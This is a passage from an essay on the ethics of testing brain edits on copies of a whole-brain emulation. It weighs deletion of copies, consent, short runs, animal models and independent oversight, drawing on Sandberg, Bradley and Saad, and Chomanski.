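The objection also applies to successful runs. At the end of the test, the engineer would have to keep, pause or delete hundreds of healthy copies. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who study how to preserve the dying for later revival, notes that some supporters of emulation regard every branch as a new person from the moment it splits off. On that view, deleting a copy would kill a person. Pausing might be better, but *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) treats the moral significance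 of temporarily turning off a conscious system as an open question.

Sandberg thinks some such endings may be less bad than death. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he says death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and because it irreversibly ends someone's experience and identity. A copy deleted after an hour, while the original continues, loses only that hour. This is plausible for an hour but much less so for ten years, in which a copy could make friends and take up work of her own.

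In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) make the most detailed case against such testing. They imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She is incoherent at first, as one would expect with model neurons built from averages, and the company spends millions of subjective years adjusting, testing and erasing her until she is useful and safe. Bradley and Saad list ten ways this could wrong her, including creating her for such a purpose, destroying her copies, making her suffer, deceiving her and watching her constantly.

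They add that we need not be sure Emma is conscious. They think it would be unreasonable to assign less than a 1 per cent chance that her interests matter as much as an ordinary person's. Even at 1 per cent, Ruth's 2,400 copies would count as 24 people in expectation, and few ethics committees would approve a trial that put 24 people at risk of madness and then killed them.

### Consent, short runs and animal models

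In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) objects that nobody can ask an emulation for permission before creating it. Ruth's case is better than Emma's in this important respect, because Ruth already exists, wants the edit and can agree to the test, and each copy would remember agreeing.

A copy who is suffering may change her mind, though, and it is doubtful that Ruth's earlier consent can bind a person who now wants something different. The engineer could promise to stop whenever a copy asked, but a copy made reckless by the edit might never ask. Bradley and Saad argue that Emma's agreement at one stage does not guarantee her agreement after her mind has changed, and that consent needs stronger evidence when a harmful procedure mainly benefits someone else. A copy of Ruth is in that position if she takes the risk so that the original can have the improvement. Live Science notes that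 current rules on self-experimentation would forbid the most painful or lethal tests even for a volunteer.

Consent also conflicts with good testing. A copy who knows that a temptation is a test may behave well for that reason. Ruth could agree in advance to some deception, as volunteers in psychology experiments do, but then every copy would know that any temptation might be staged.

Short runs would reduce both the copies' suffering and what each copy loses when it ends. Three hundred one-day runs contain less than a year of experience, while 300 ten-year runs contain 3,000 years. But a one-day run cannot reveal delayed madness or a slow change of goals, so answering Yudkowsky's objections would require long runs, which create the people with the most to lose.

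The engineer could also stop a run as soon as Ruth's brain showed signs of pain or distress. Bradley and Saad reply that this works only for states that scientists can recognise from human brains, and that Emma would spend much of her training in states far outside the human range. This is a modest argument for staying within the range, where the known signs of suffering are more likely to be reliable. Switching off the capacity for pain is less attractive, since it would probably impair the emulation and would change the brain the engineer was trying to test.

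Starting with animals would catch some crude failures before anyone edited a person. Sandberg suggests giving virtual mice virtual painkillers, but he says researchers will probably need experiments on real animals to make the virtual ones accurate. In the preprint of their paper, Bradley and Saad note that after years of failed attempts, simulations of a worm with 302 neurons have only recently begun to work, and only for a few kinds of behaviour. Researchers could learn from an emulated mouse whether an edit causes seizures or compulsive eating, but not whether it would make Ruth disloyal.

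Better oversight would reduce the danger of abuse. The *Ethics Framework* of the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, calls for oversight to be in place before it is needed. Chomanski argues that emulations are extremely vulnerable because one operator may control everything they need, and that several competing institutions would protect them better than one central authority. For example, an independent body could hold its own copy of Ruth's saved state and have the power to halt a run. That would protect her from a careless company, but a well-supervised test could still produce copies who suffered.

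The most defensible plan would probably use short runs to look for immediate failures, and then give the edit to volunteers who meant to keep it. Doctors would follow these volunteers as patients for years, and nobody would delete them when the study ended. Because they would be different people in different circumstances, they would also provide evidence that copies of Ruth cannot. But there would be far fewer volunteers than copies. If 30 volunteers lived with the edit for ten years and none came to harm, the upper limit on the failure rate over that time would still be about 10 per cent.
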